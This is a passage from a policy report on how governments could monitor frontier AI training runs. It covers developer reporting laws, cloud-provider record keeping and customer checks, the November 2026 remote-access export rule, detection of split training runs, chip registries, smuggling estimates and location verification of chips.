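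Developers report other information to the California Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Normally every three months, large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries could reveal a powerful model before its release, but only after the company has trained it enough to use.

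New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows the same pattern but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's is $1 million per violation.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, citing these two laws and similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts. The frameworks explain to the public how a company says it manages risk, but they don't show regulators how many large training runs the company has under way.

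### Who must report a run before it ends

Of the measures below, only the EU AI Act now legally requires developers to report a training run before or during training. The United States had a similar requirement under Executive Order 14110 and has not replaced it.

| Measure | What the developer reports, and when | Recipient | Notice before or during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 and proposed 2024 rule | Current and planned runs; quarterly under the proposed rule | Commerce Department | Yes, until January 2025 |
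| EU AI Act | A model that meets or will meet the threshold; within two weeks | European Commission | Yes, for models intended for the EU market |
| California SB 53 | Safety information at release; internal-use risks, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days or 24 hours | The public; Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety information at release; incidents within 72 hours | The public; Department of Financial Services | No |
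| US Executive Order 14409 | Access to a model for up to 30 days before wider release | Federal agencies | No; the scheme is voluntary |
| US demand of October 2026 | Security incidents involving models | White House task force | No |

### Reporting how AI builds AI

Another proposal, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, but not to register individual training runs. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the framework in October. Two months earlier, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had described how such a requirement would work.

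The August blueprint would cover developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would report every quarter on how far they had automated their research, and would report any material change within four business days of discovering it. The timetable is based on American securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly accounts and to report major events within days. ARI argues that automated research could speed up progress in every area of risk, and that human oversight tends to shrink as automation grows. A regulator's standards might already be out of date by the time of its ordinary review.

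ARI wants the filings to be based on quantities that an examiner can audit, such as the share of a company's computing power used for autonomous work in each category of research and the share of the AI's outputs that a person has reviewed. Softer estimates, such as how many hours of human work the AI has replaced, would only supplement these. The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety and oversight.

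The compute figure could also help monitor training. To state what share of its computing power went to autonomous research, a company must account for the total, which an examiner could compare with the company's chips and declared runs. The blueprint doesn't propose this comparison, and a developer could still begin a large run without giving specific notice.

The bills before Congress don't fill the gap either. The closest, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, would produce descriptions of models rather than a register of training runs. According to Alston & Bird, it would require developers to disclose the computing power they used to train and run a model. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce this with its existing powers, and the bill creates no new penalties.

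In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have introduced a bill that would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In the Senate, a bipartisan group proposed disclosure rules in September, again with the Federal Trade Commission as enforcer, according to Gold's *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). Neither account mentions registration of training runs.

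Congress might even reduce the number of reports. A draft bill described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks but bar states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. No such change was imminent in the autumn. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

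### When the developer is the only source

A regulator that has only the developer's report can check whether it is complete and consistent, but not whether it is true. A company that wants to stay below a threshold could choose convenient assumptions about which computation counts, and the regulator would need the company's own logs to challenge them. If the company leaves out a run, the regulator has no document to examine.

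Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California's law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published a year after the law passed, is more favourable to the law. It calls the law a critical first step and values it mainly as a source of evidence for later policy. The report describes an approach first set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies have the power to check.

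The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Singer and colleagues also conclude that California needs to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state would rely on both for verification. The report's writers are close to the system, and since working on the report, one has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

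Defenders of self-reporting can answer that a regulator need not trust companies if lying costs them enough. The strength of this answer depends on the law. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $20 billion thinks a false report has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. The EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, so the expected cost is $60 million. Under California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation, the expected cost is $100,000, which is negligible compared with the cost of a frontier training run. Damage to the company's reputation could cost more than either fine, but only if someone discovers the false report.

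The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* warns that companies may fail to alert the authorities because they fear legal liability or leaks of trade secrets. ARI's blueprint tries to change these incentives. It would punish knowingly false statements and failure to keep records, protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith, and never penalise a truthful disclosure in itself. It would also place government examiners at each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. The examiners would probably encourage honest reporting more than the penalties would, because they would make violations more likely to be discovered.

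Whistleblowers can also raise the chance of detecting an unreported run, because a company would struggle to conceal a frontier run from its own engineers. Some AI workers have been willing to speak publicly about risk. According to the Institute for Progress, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. But reporting one's employer is much riskier than signing a letter with a thousand colleagues.

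Whistleblowers are also better placed to expose a hidden run than a false FLOP count, because hundreds of people may know that a run took place while only a few know how the company calculated the count. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude the engineers who schedule the chips. California's general labour law protects other employees who report a breach of the law, but hiding a run would not breach SB 53, because it does not require companies to report their runs.

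The 2024 federal proposal would have partly addressed the reliance on developers' own accounts by separately requiring companies to report large clusters. Whenever a developer rented its chips, Commerce would also have received a report from the company that owned them.

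## Using cloud providers and data centres as record keepers

When a developer rents chips, the company that owns them has its own record of how many the developer used and for how long. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues proposed giving these compute providers a formal role between AI developers and the government, similar to banks' role in enforcing anti-money-laundering laws. Providers would secure customers' models against theft, keep records of who used how much computing power, and verify customers' identities and some basic facts about their work. In some cases they would also enforce the rules by cutting customers off.

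Using cloud providers as record keepers would save a regulator a lot of work, because each provider serves many developers and can pick out the largest from its own accounts. It is also more flexible than restricting chip sales, since a provider can withdraw computing power from a customer that breaks the rules, while an exporter can't easily take back a chip.

Under Heim and colleagues' proposal, providers would usually keep their records until the authorities had legal grounds to request them, such as a warrant. The exception could be very large training runs, which providers would have to report routinely.

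A provider's records are most useful as a check on a developer when the provider has no stake in that developer, which is rare among the leading companies. Google, Meta and xAI train models on their own chips, Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to in-house computing, so that a company could not avoid them by calling its use internal. That would close a legal loophole, but the regulator would still have only the company's own records to rely on.

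### What providers already record

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes the data that cloud providers already log for billing and maintenance, drawing on work by Heim and colleagues.

| Data | Does the provider already have it? | Use in monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, length of rental | Yes, for reservations and billing | Gives a ceiling on the computation |
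| Traffic between machines, traffic in and out of the site, energy use | Yes, for looking after the equipment | Helps to separate training from other work |
| How busy each chip's cores and memory are | Some providers collect it | Gives a closer estimate of the computation |
| The customer's code, training data and settings | No | Would show what the customer is training, and how |

Suppose Meta had rented the chips for Llama 3.1 405B. From the bill alone, the provider could have calculated that training used at most 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly above the American thresholds. With readings of how busy the chips were, it could have lowered the estimate to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below those thresholds but still above the EU's. A provider that has only the bill will therefore flag some customers unnecessarily.

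Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably tell, without opening a customer's files, what type of work is running, such as training or inference, and how much computation it uses. That doesn't establish how accurately they can recognise training, and Seferis and Fist note that the public datasets of cloud workloads don't represent frontier training.

A provider can't tell what data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", which uses security features in the hardware, will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that building the necessary technology into AI chips and servers would take two to four years.

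### Identifying the customer

Usage logs are of little use to a regulator unless the provider knows whose usage they describe. Providers can learn this through customer identification, which banks call "know your customer". For example, if a company registered in Singapore asks a data centre in Malaysia for 1,000 H100s for a year, the data centre would need to identify the company for its logs to be of much use to a regulator.

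The data centre first has to establish that a corporate customer exists and that the person signing the contract is authorised to act for it. Providers already collect names, billing addresses, payment details and login IP addresses. This is enough to send a bill, but a working credit card doesn't prove who controls an account.

The data centre must next find out who owns the customer. The Singapore company might belong to a holding company whose parent is in Shenzhen. This is usually the hardest step, because the data centre depends on company registers that vary in quality and on documents the customer supplies.

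The data centre's operator then asks the customer what the chips are for. The operator can't verify the answer directly, but it can compare the answer with its logs. If the customer said it would run a chatbot, but for three months the traffic between its machines looks like training, the operator has a reason to ask again.

A data centre has to add up everything a customer is buying, including through other accounts with the same owner. At 30% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would perform about 9.4 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, just short of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Another 100 chips on a second account would take the total past it. The data centre can add the two accounts together only if it has traced them to the same owner.

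Finally, the provider acts on the result. Depending on the law, it might file the information, report the customer to the government, apply for a licence or refuse the business.

### Two American proposals from 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and of each customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone with substantial control or at least 25% of the ownership. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce within 15 days about any transaction that let a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks.

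The proposal left out American customers, though providers would have had to check which customers were American. Heim and colleagues recommended also keeping records on domestic customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model, since an American company could just as well produce a dangerous model.

Commerce had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. The revocation removed the presidential instruction to collect reports on foreign customers' AI training. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so Commerce kept the power to finish that half of the rule.

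California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered domestic customers too. One clause applied to operators of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, the same cutoff as in Commerce's proposed reporting rule. Before a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have had to keep its records for seven years, show them to the state's Attorney General on request, and be able to shut down everything the customer was running.

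This was close to what Heim and colleagues had in mind, with records that stay at the provider until an official asks for them. But the cutoff had the same weakness as the one in the federal rule. The clause would not have applied to a provider with 20,000 H100s, even though such a provider could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about six and a half months. SB 53, which California passed a year after the veto, has no equivalent clause.

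### The remote-access rule of November 2026

For years, American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips but not from renting the same chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, decided in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover supplying computing power through the cloud. It reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on American chips in Malaysia.

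The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) narrowed that exemption on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which adds section 15 CFR 744.24 to the export regulations. A company now needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them abroad, if it knows that they will go into a data centre that gives a "significant volume" of computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies are headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or have an ultimate parent that is. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea.

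The rule took effect without prior public consultation, though BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

The licence requirement applies to the chips rather than the rental service, so BIS can use its ordinary power over exports. Its power over rental is less certain. The think tank IAPS finds in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that export controls "do not clearly reach" computing power rented through the cloud. The House of Representatives passed the act in January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The act would give BIS explicit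 authority over remote access, although IAPS considers the Senate version's definition of cloud services too narrow.

The rule regulates exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover a data centre in Virginia that rents chips to a Chinese company. The 2024 proposal would have required the operator to identify that customer.

#### How much computing power is "significant"

The threshold is an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operations. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. It is half as fast with 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. The threshold therefore corresponds to about 760 H100s, or about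 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

By the earlier estimate for GPT-4, 760 H100s would need almost three years to repeat its training run. They would need about 70 years to match Grok 4's. However, DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links, and 760 H100s could supply that many hours in five months. The limit is low enough to keep a Chinese company from training a frontier model on chips rented at a single data centre, but it would still allow the company to train a capable model efficiently.

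Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as applying to the computing power a customer can access, and TPP measures speed, not total computation. A customer with 2,000 H100s for one afternoon would exceed the threshold, while a customer with 700 H100s for three years would not, although those 700 chips could perform about as many operations in that time as GPT-4's training took. The advantage is that an operator can apply the limit by counting chips, without estimating utilisation or knowing what the customer ran.

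The count covers "linked data centres" as well as single ones. Morrison Foerster describes linked centres as sites with network connections that let them share resources, balance work and copy data as a unified whole. If an operator gives a Chinese company 400 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 in Singapore, each site provides about 6.3 million TPP, which is below the limit. Their combined total exceeds it, but the two are combined only if the sites are linked.

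#### What an operator has to find out

BIS expects data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including direct and indirect ownership. Under US export law, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company, including a data centre, deliberately avoids learning the facts.

In the earlier example, the 1,000 H100s come to 15.8 million TPP. If the Singapore company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, anyone supplying those chips for that purpose needs a licence, which BIS will consider case by case. If the customer is a reseller, the data centre also has to look at the reseller's customers, because the rule covers indirect access.

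The checks continue after the chips arrive. If a data centre later starts providing a company covered by the rule with computing power above the limit, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators therefore have to keep their records of who owns each customer up to date, since a Chinese group might acquire an existing customer. Data centres that were already serving covered companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

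The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. To apply this exemption, the operator has to know what the customer is using the chips for, which isn't in its billing records. It must rely on the customer's description or try to infer the use from its logs. Large recommender systems also need training, so finding that a customer is training a model wouldn't establish whether the exemption applies.

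Lawyers have identified several unresolved points. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as subjects for industry comment, and discusses how the 90-day deadline interacts with the recommender exemption. It also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable". It is unclear from the law firms' summaries whether the limit applies to each customer or to all of a data centre's Chinese customers combined, because Morrison Foerster writes of computing power for "companies" while Wiley writes of "an entity". Until BIS clarifies this, a cautious operator would apply the limit to the combined total.

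BIS had already used customer identification as a condition of sale. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences for sending Nvidia's H200 chips to China if, among other conditions, the recipient had shown sufficient security procedures, according to the rule in the Federal Register. The requirements include "Know Your Customer" procedures to prevent remote access by unauthorised parties, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Here the record keeper is a company in the country the controls are meant to restrain, so Washington has less reason to trust the records.

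The November rule is of limited use for monitoring training. It gives data centres around the world a reason to identify their large customers, which most of the other proposals also require. But operators don't have to log or report training runs, and the government learns about a customer mainly when someone applies for a licence.

### Runs split among providers

A developer that wants to avoid a threshold could divide one training run among several accounts or providers. A system in which each provider checks only its own records could miss the run, because every part may look too small to matter. Banks face the same problem with customers who break a large cash deposit into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring.

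Seferis and Fist consider three ways a developer might hide training from cloud providers. In a sequential split, one provider's machines do part of the training and another's continue from the partly trained model. In a parallel split, several sites train at the same time and regularly combine their results. A developer might also disguise training as another workload, such as inference or a weather simulation.

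They think all three are probably detectable, because splitting a run changes the paperwork but not what the training requires. Even if other activity is added to disguise it, the run still needs the same number of operations, fast links between chips, and enough speed to finish before the model is out of date.

Seferis and Fist's method starts by sorting workloads. A workload that exceeds set levels of total computation, speed and traffic between machines counts as training, and one that exceeds only some of them counts as potential training. The level for total computation has to be far below the legal threshold so that the parts of a split training run are still detected. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, they suggest 10²⁴.

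The second stage adds up a customer's suspicious workloads, both those that followed one another and those that ran together while exchanging large amounts of data. An inspector takes a closer look if the total exceeds the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to reach it within three or four years. Seferis and Fist don't try to catch slower runs because they assume that a developer will want to finish within about 18 months, and that a model that takes three years to make will be well behind the frontier.

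Seferis and Fist base their method on the technical requirements of training and did not test it on real cloud records. The speed criterion could produce many false alarms. Performing 10²⁶ operations in three years requires about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is the theoretical peak of roughly 1,070 H100s. The 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide would fill almost 19,000 clusters of that size, and many of those chips run chatbots. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms, arguing that few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Far more can afford a thousand chips, however, so an inspector would need a reliable way to rule out customers who are only doing inference.

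#### What pooling requires

A provider that sees only part of a training run cannot calculate the run's total computation. Seferis and Fist therefore assume that providers will report large workloads to each other or to a central body, though they say this is only partly happening so far. The reports would have to cover each workload's computation, speed, dates and data traffic. To protect privacy, providers could use code numbers instead of customers' names.

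Routine reporting goes further than having providers hold their data until an official has grounds to ask for it. It is necessary when a training run is split across providers, because nobody has grounds to ask until someone has combined their records.

The pool also has to include smaller companies. Seferis and Fist expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of hosting a frontier training run, but a provider too small to host the whole run may still be able to host a tenth of it. If the pool excluded such providers, a developer could split a run and place the parts outside the pool.

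Code numbers work only if two providers give the same customer the same number, which requires both to have traced the customer to the same owner. Seferis and Fist's method also depends heavily on these ownership checks, because it searches one customer's workloads at a time. If two companies conceal a common owner, their workloads will appear unrelated. Traffic records could help, because a partly trained model has to move from one provider to the next, and sites training in parallel have to keep exchanging data, whatever names are on the accounts.

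Seferis and Fist regard politics as the main obstacle, because the pool would cover the world only if the United States, the EU and China all took part. A national pool would be easier to set up and would still catch a run split among domestic providers. American banking law makes it a crime to split deposits to avoid a report (known as structuring), even if the money is legal, and a compute law could discourage split runs by treating them the same way.

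#### Training over long distances

A parallel split is hard today because chips in ordinary training combine their results after every batch, and for a frontier model each exchange involves about as much data as the model contains.

Researchers have been reducing how much chips need to communicate during training. In experiments from 2023 and 2024 that Seferis and Fist cite, groups of chips worked separately for many batches before combining their results, which cut traffic about 500-fold with similar performance. The models had at most about a billion parameters, and the researchers used only four servers with eight H100s each. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used a similar method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on machines across three continents. The training run used about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly one six-hundredth of the computation for Llama 3.1 405B.

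Even after a 500-fold reduction, cloud providers could still see the traffic from training a frontier model. At two bytes per weight, an update to all 405 billion of Llama's weights takes up 810 gigabytes. Training a model of that size takes about a million batches, so the sites would still have to combine their results about 2,000 times. In an 80-day run, each site would send out 810 gigabytes roughly every hour. Providers usually charge for such traffic. Other customers also move large amounts of data, for example to store video, but Seferis and Fist point out that the regular timing would help identify training.

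Training a model across distant data centres is not suspicious in itself. Google trained the first Gemini Ultra across several of its own data centres, using its fast private network. A company that operates all the sites can report the total computing power used.

Seferis and Fist say their method would fail for training that needs almost no communication between sites. A developer might, for instance, train the parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and join them at the end. Researchers have reported success with this on a small scale, but Seferis and Fist did not know of any frontier model trained that way. If it became practical, they think regulators might need checks in the chips themselves.

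Reinforcement learning may create a similar problem sooner. While a model is producing attempts at a task, each copy can work on its own, sending back only text and occasionally receiving updated weights. To a provider that hosted only this stage, the work would look much like inference. Generating the attempts takes about a quarter of the computation, by the operation counts given earlier, if the developer trains once on each attempt, and more if it discards many of them. The provider's logs could show how much computation took place, but the regulator would need the developer's records to know that it was part of a training run.

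## Keeping track of the chips and finding undeclared data centres

A cloud provider can log only what happens on its own chips, and a developer's report covers only the training runs it declares. Neither record covers a data centre the authorities don't know about. To rule out undeclared data centres, an inspector needs a list of chips compiled independently of the companies that run them.

Every other check depends on how complete the list of declared chips is. Suppose an operator declares 100,000 chips and an inspector examines 1,000 of them at random. The inspector can learn a lot about the declared chips from this sample. But if the operator keeps another 20,000 in a building it never mentioned, no sample of the declared chips, however large, will include them.

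Even a list that was 99% complete would leave out about 200,000 of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count. If the missing chips were H100s in a single cluster running at 30% utilisation, they could repeat Grok 4's training run in a little over three months.

### A registry of chips

Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a chip registry in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne, an entry might hold the chip's serial number, the company that bought it and the place or country where it is used. Keeping the entries accurate would require updates at four points in a chip's life.

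At manufacture, the chipmaker would register every chip that passes its tests. An inspector can check the total independently because few firms make the chips and their memory. If each chip needs six stacks of memory and the memory makers have delivered six million stacks, a chipmaker that registers only 900,000 chips would have to account for the other 100,000.

When a chip is sold, both the seller and the buyer would report the transfer. The first buyer is often not the final user. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher quoted in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), said that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching that user. A registry that recorded only the chipmaker's sales would lose track of most chips at the server manufacturer.

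**Resale** needs the same pair of reports, but second-hand dealers are smaller and more numerous than chipmakers, and harder to supervise. When a chip is **scrapped**, the owner would have to return it or destroy it in front of a witness. Otherwise the owner could report a working chip as broken and sell it.

With all four kinds of entry, an inspector can check that the number of chips made equals the number that owners declare plus the number scrapped. Nuclear inspectors keep similar accounts for uranium and plutonium. A shortfall sets an upper limit on the size of a hidden data centre, though it doesn't reveal where the missing chips are.

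A chip registry would fail if buyers used false names. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from TSMC. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* cites the case as a sign of how sophisticated illicit buying has become. A registry could have recorded the right number of chips and still listed the wrong owner for all of them.

The chips already in use are a larger problem, because nobody registered them when they left the factory. Chipmakers' sales records would identify the first buyers. A government could then require current owners on its territory to register their chips by a certain date and penalise anyone later found with an unregistered one. Most cloud companies would probably comply, since they have little to hide and penalties could do them a lot of harm, but owners of smuggled chips would not. Newer chips will gradually outnumber the old ones,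 so unregistered chips should become a smaller share of the total, though they can still be used to train models.

### How many chips go missing

American export controls provide the best evidence on how easily chips escape supervision. Smugglers have been moving restricted chips into China since the controls began in 2022, but estimates of how many are very uncertain. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025), Grunewald and Fist combined public evidence with a probabilistic model. Their estimates for 2024 ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, according to CNAS's announcement of the paper. Tavenner cites a later estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 combined, about 2% of all the frontier chips Koopmanschap and Barten counted.

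The estimates vary because researchers have to extrapolate from the schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed. More than ten are known, which gives a minimum. Feldgoise points out that the total depends heavily on whether the undetected share is 50% or 90%. If the known cases involved 50,000 chips, for instance, the total would be 100,000 at 50% and 500,000 at 90%.

Individual cases can be very large. In March 2026, US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues for allegedly diverting servers with Nvidia chips to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* values the scheme at $2.5 billion and says the accused allegedly faked documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. An inspector who only counts boxes or reads labels could miss this. Citing Bloomberg, AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip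 Smuggling?* reports that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that smugglers are getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). US authorities have hidden location trackers in shipments they consider high-risk, according to Reuters reporting cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker in a crate can expose a smuggling route, but it stops being useful once someone unpacks the server.

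### Locating a chip by signal delay

After a chip is sold, an inspector could use the chip itself to check its location. GPS can be accurate to a few metres, but its signals may not reach the inside of a data centre, and IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Methods based on nearby Wi-Fi networks or mobile masts are also easy to manipulate. Brass and Aarne therefore favour measuring how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back.

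The check uses a trusted server in a known place and a secret cryptographic key stored in the chip. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server checks the signature and measures the time that has passed. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The maximum distance is then:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here t is the round-trip time and v is the speed of the signal. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a reply after one millisecond means the chip is within about 100 km of the server. In a vacuum, light travels at about 300,000 km per second, so the limit for any kind of link is about 150 km. The true distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay.

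A quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light. A chip can look farther away than it is if the operator delays the reply or the network is congested.

This is often enough to rule out a country. A chip in Kuala Lumpur could answer a server in Singapore, about 300 km away, in several milliseconds. Any reply within 12 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,800 km of Singapore, and Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 1,900 km away. If smugglers moved the chip to China and left a relay computer in Kuala Lumpur, the relay would lack the key, so it would have to forward the number to China, which would take too long.

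The check is less useful near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a one-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi rules out China only if the signal travelled by fibre. Hong Kong is too close to Shenzhen for signal delay to distinguish between them reliably.

Locating a chip is harder than ruling out a location. An inspector would have to combine response delays measured from several servers, and IAPS puts the precision at between about 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the method. Operators could distort the result by delaying some replies more than others. They could also use private fibre links, which carry signals faster than the public internet and would make a chip seem closer than it is if the calculation assumes ordinary traffic. Brass and Aarne think these problems need more research, but they think the simpler check for smuggling, which may need only new software, is probably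 worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

The method depends on the chip's key staying secret. Someone who extracted the key could put it in another computer near the server and move the real chip anywhere. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose instead identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

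Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared signal delay with other ways to locate a chip, including physical inspections, video inspections, inspections by mail and inventory software. They wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and concluded that only physical inspections and signal delay currently qualify. In more than ten million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay. They still recommend inspections to follow up on leads from signal delay, because measuring delay can't recover a chip.

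### What a location leaves open

The main limitation of a location check is that it can't establish what the chip is computing. A chip sends back the same signed number whether it is training a model, answering chatbot users or sitting idle. The check helps with monitoring training by confirming that the chips in a registry are where their owners claim.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Only customer identification or the new remote-access rule could help tell these cases apart. The article also argues that tracking is not feasible at scale because it would take vast infrastructure and international cooperation. That is a reasonable objection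 to following every chip in real time, but the periodic checks that IAPS describes need only a network of servers and chips that can respond to them.

Signal delay may also fail to distinguish between nearby data centres. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An operator could therefore move chips from a declared site to an undeclared one across town without the measurement showing the move.

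A chip that stops responding may be broken, in storage or in China. Brass and Aarne would treat an unexplained failure to respond as grounds for investigation. That works if few chips stop responding for innocent reasons and there are enough staff to investigate the rest. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that BIS, the US export-control office, has extremely limited resources for such work.

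### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make checks of this kind compulsory for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). It would have required chipmakers to add location-verification technology to the chips before export.

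The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a wider choice of methods. Depending on what the department requires, exporters could comply through facility inspections, signals from the chip or attestations, which in this bill are the company's own statements rather than ones signed by a chip. A clause quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, using methods that are "feasible and appropriate" at the time.

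The options differ greatly in strength. A ping would give the government evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's honesty, while company attestations would add little to existing self-reporting. Rehman objects that the bill describes inspections as "periodic" but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice, so an operator might bring chips back before a visit and move them out afterwards. If Commerce chose the easiest option, the law could come into force without making smuggling much harder.

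#### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chipmakers including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Foster said the company put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

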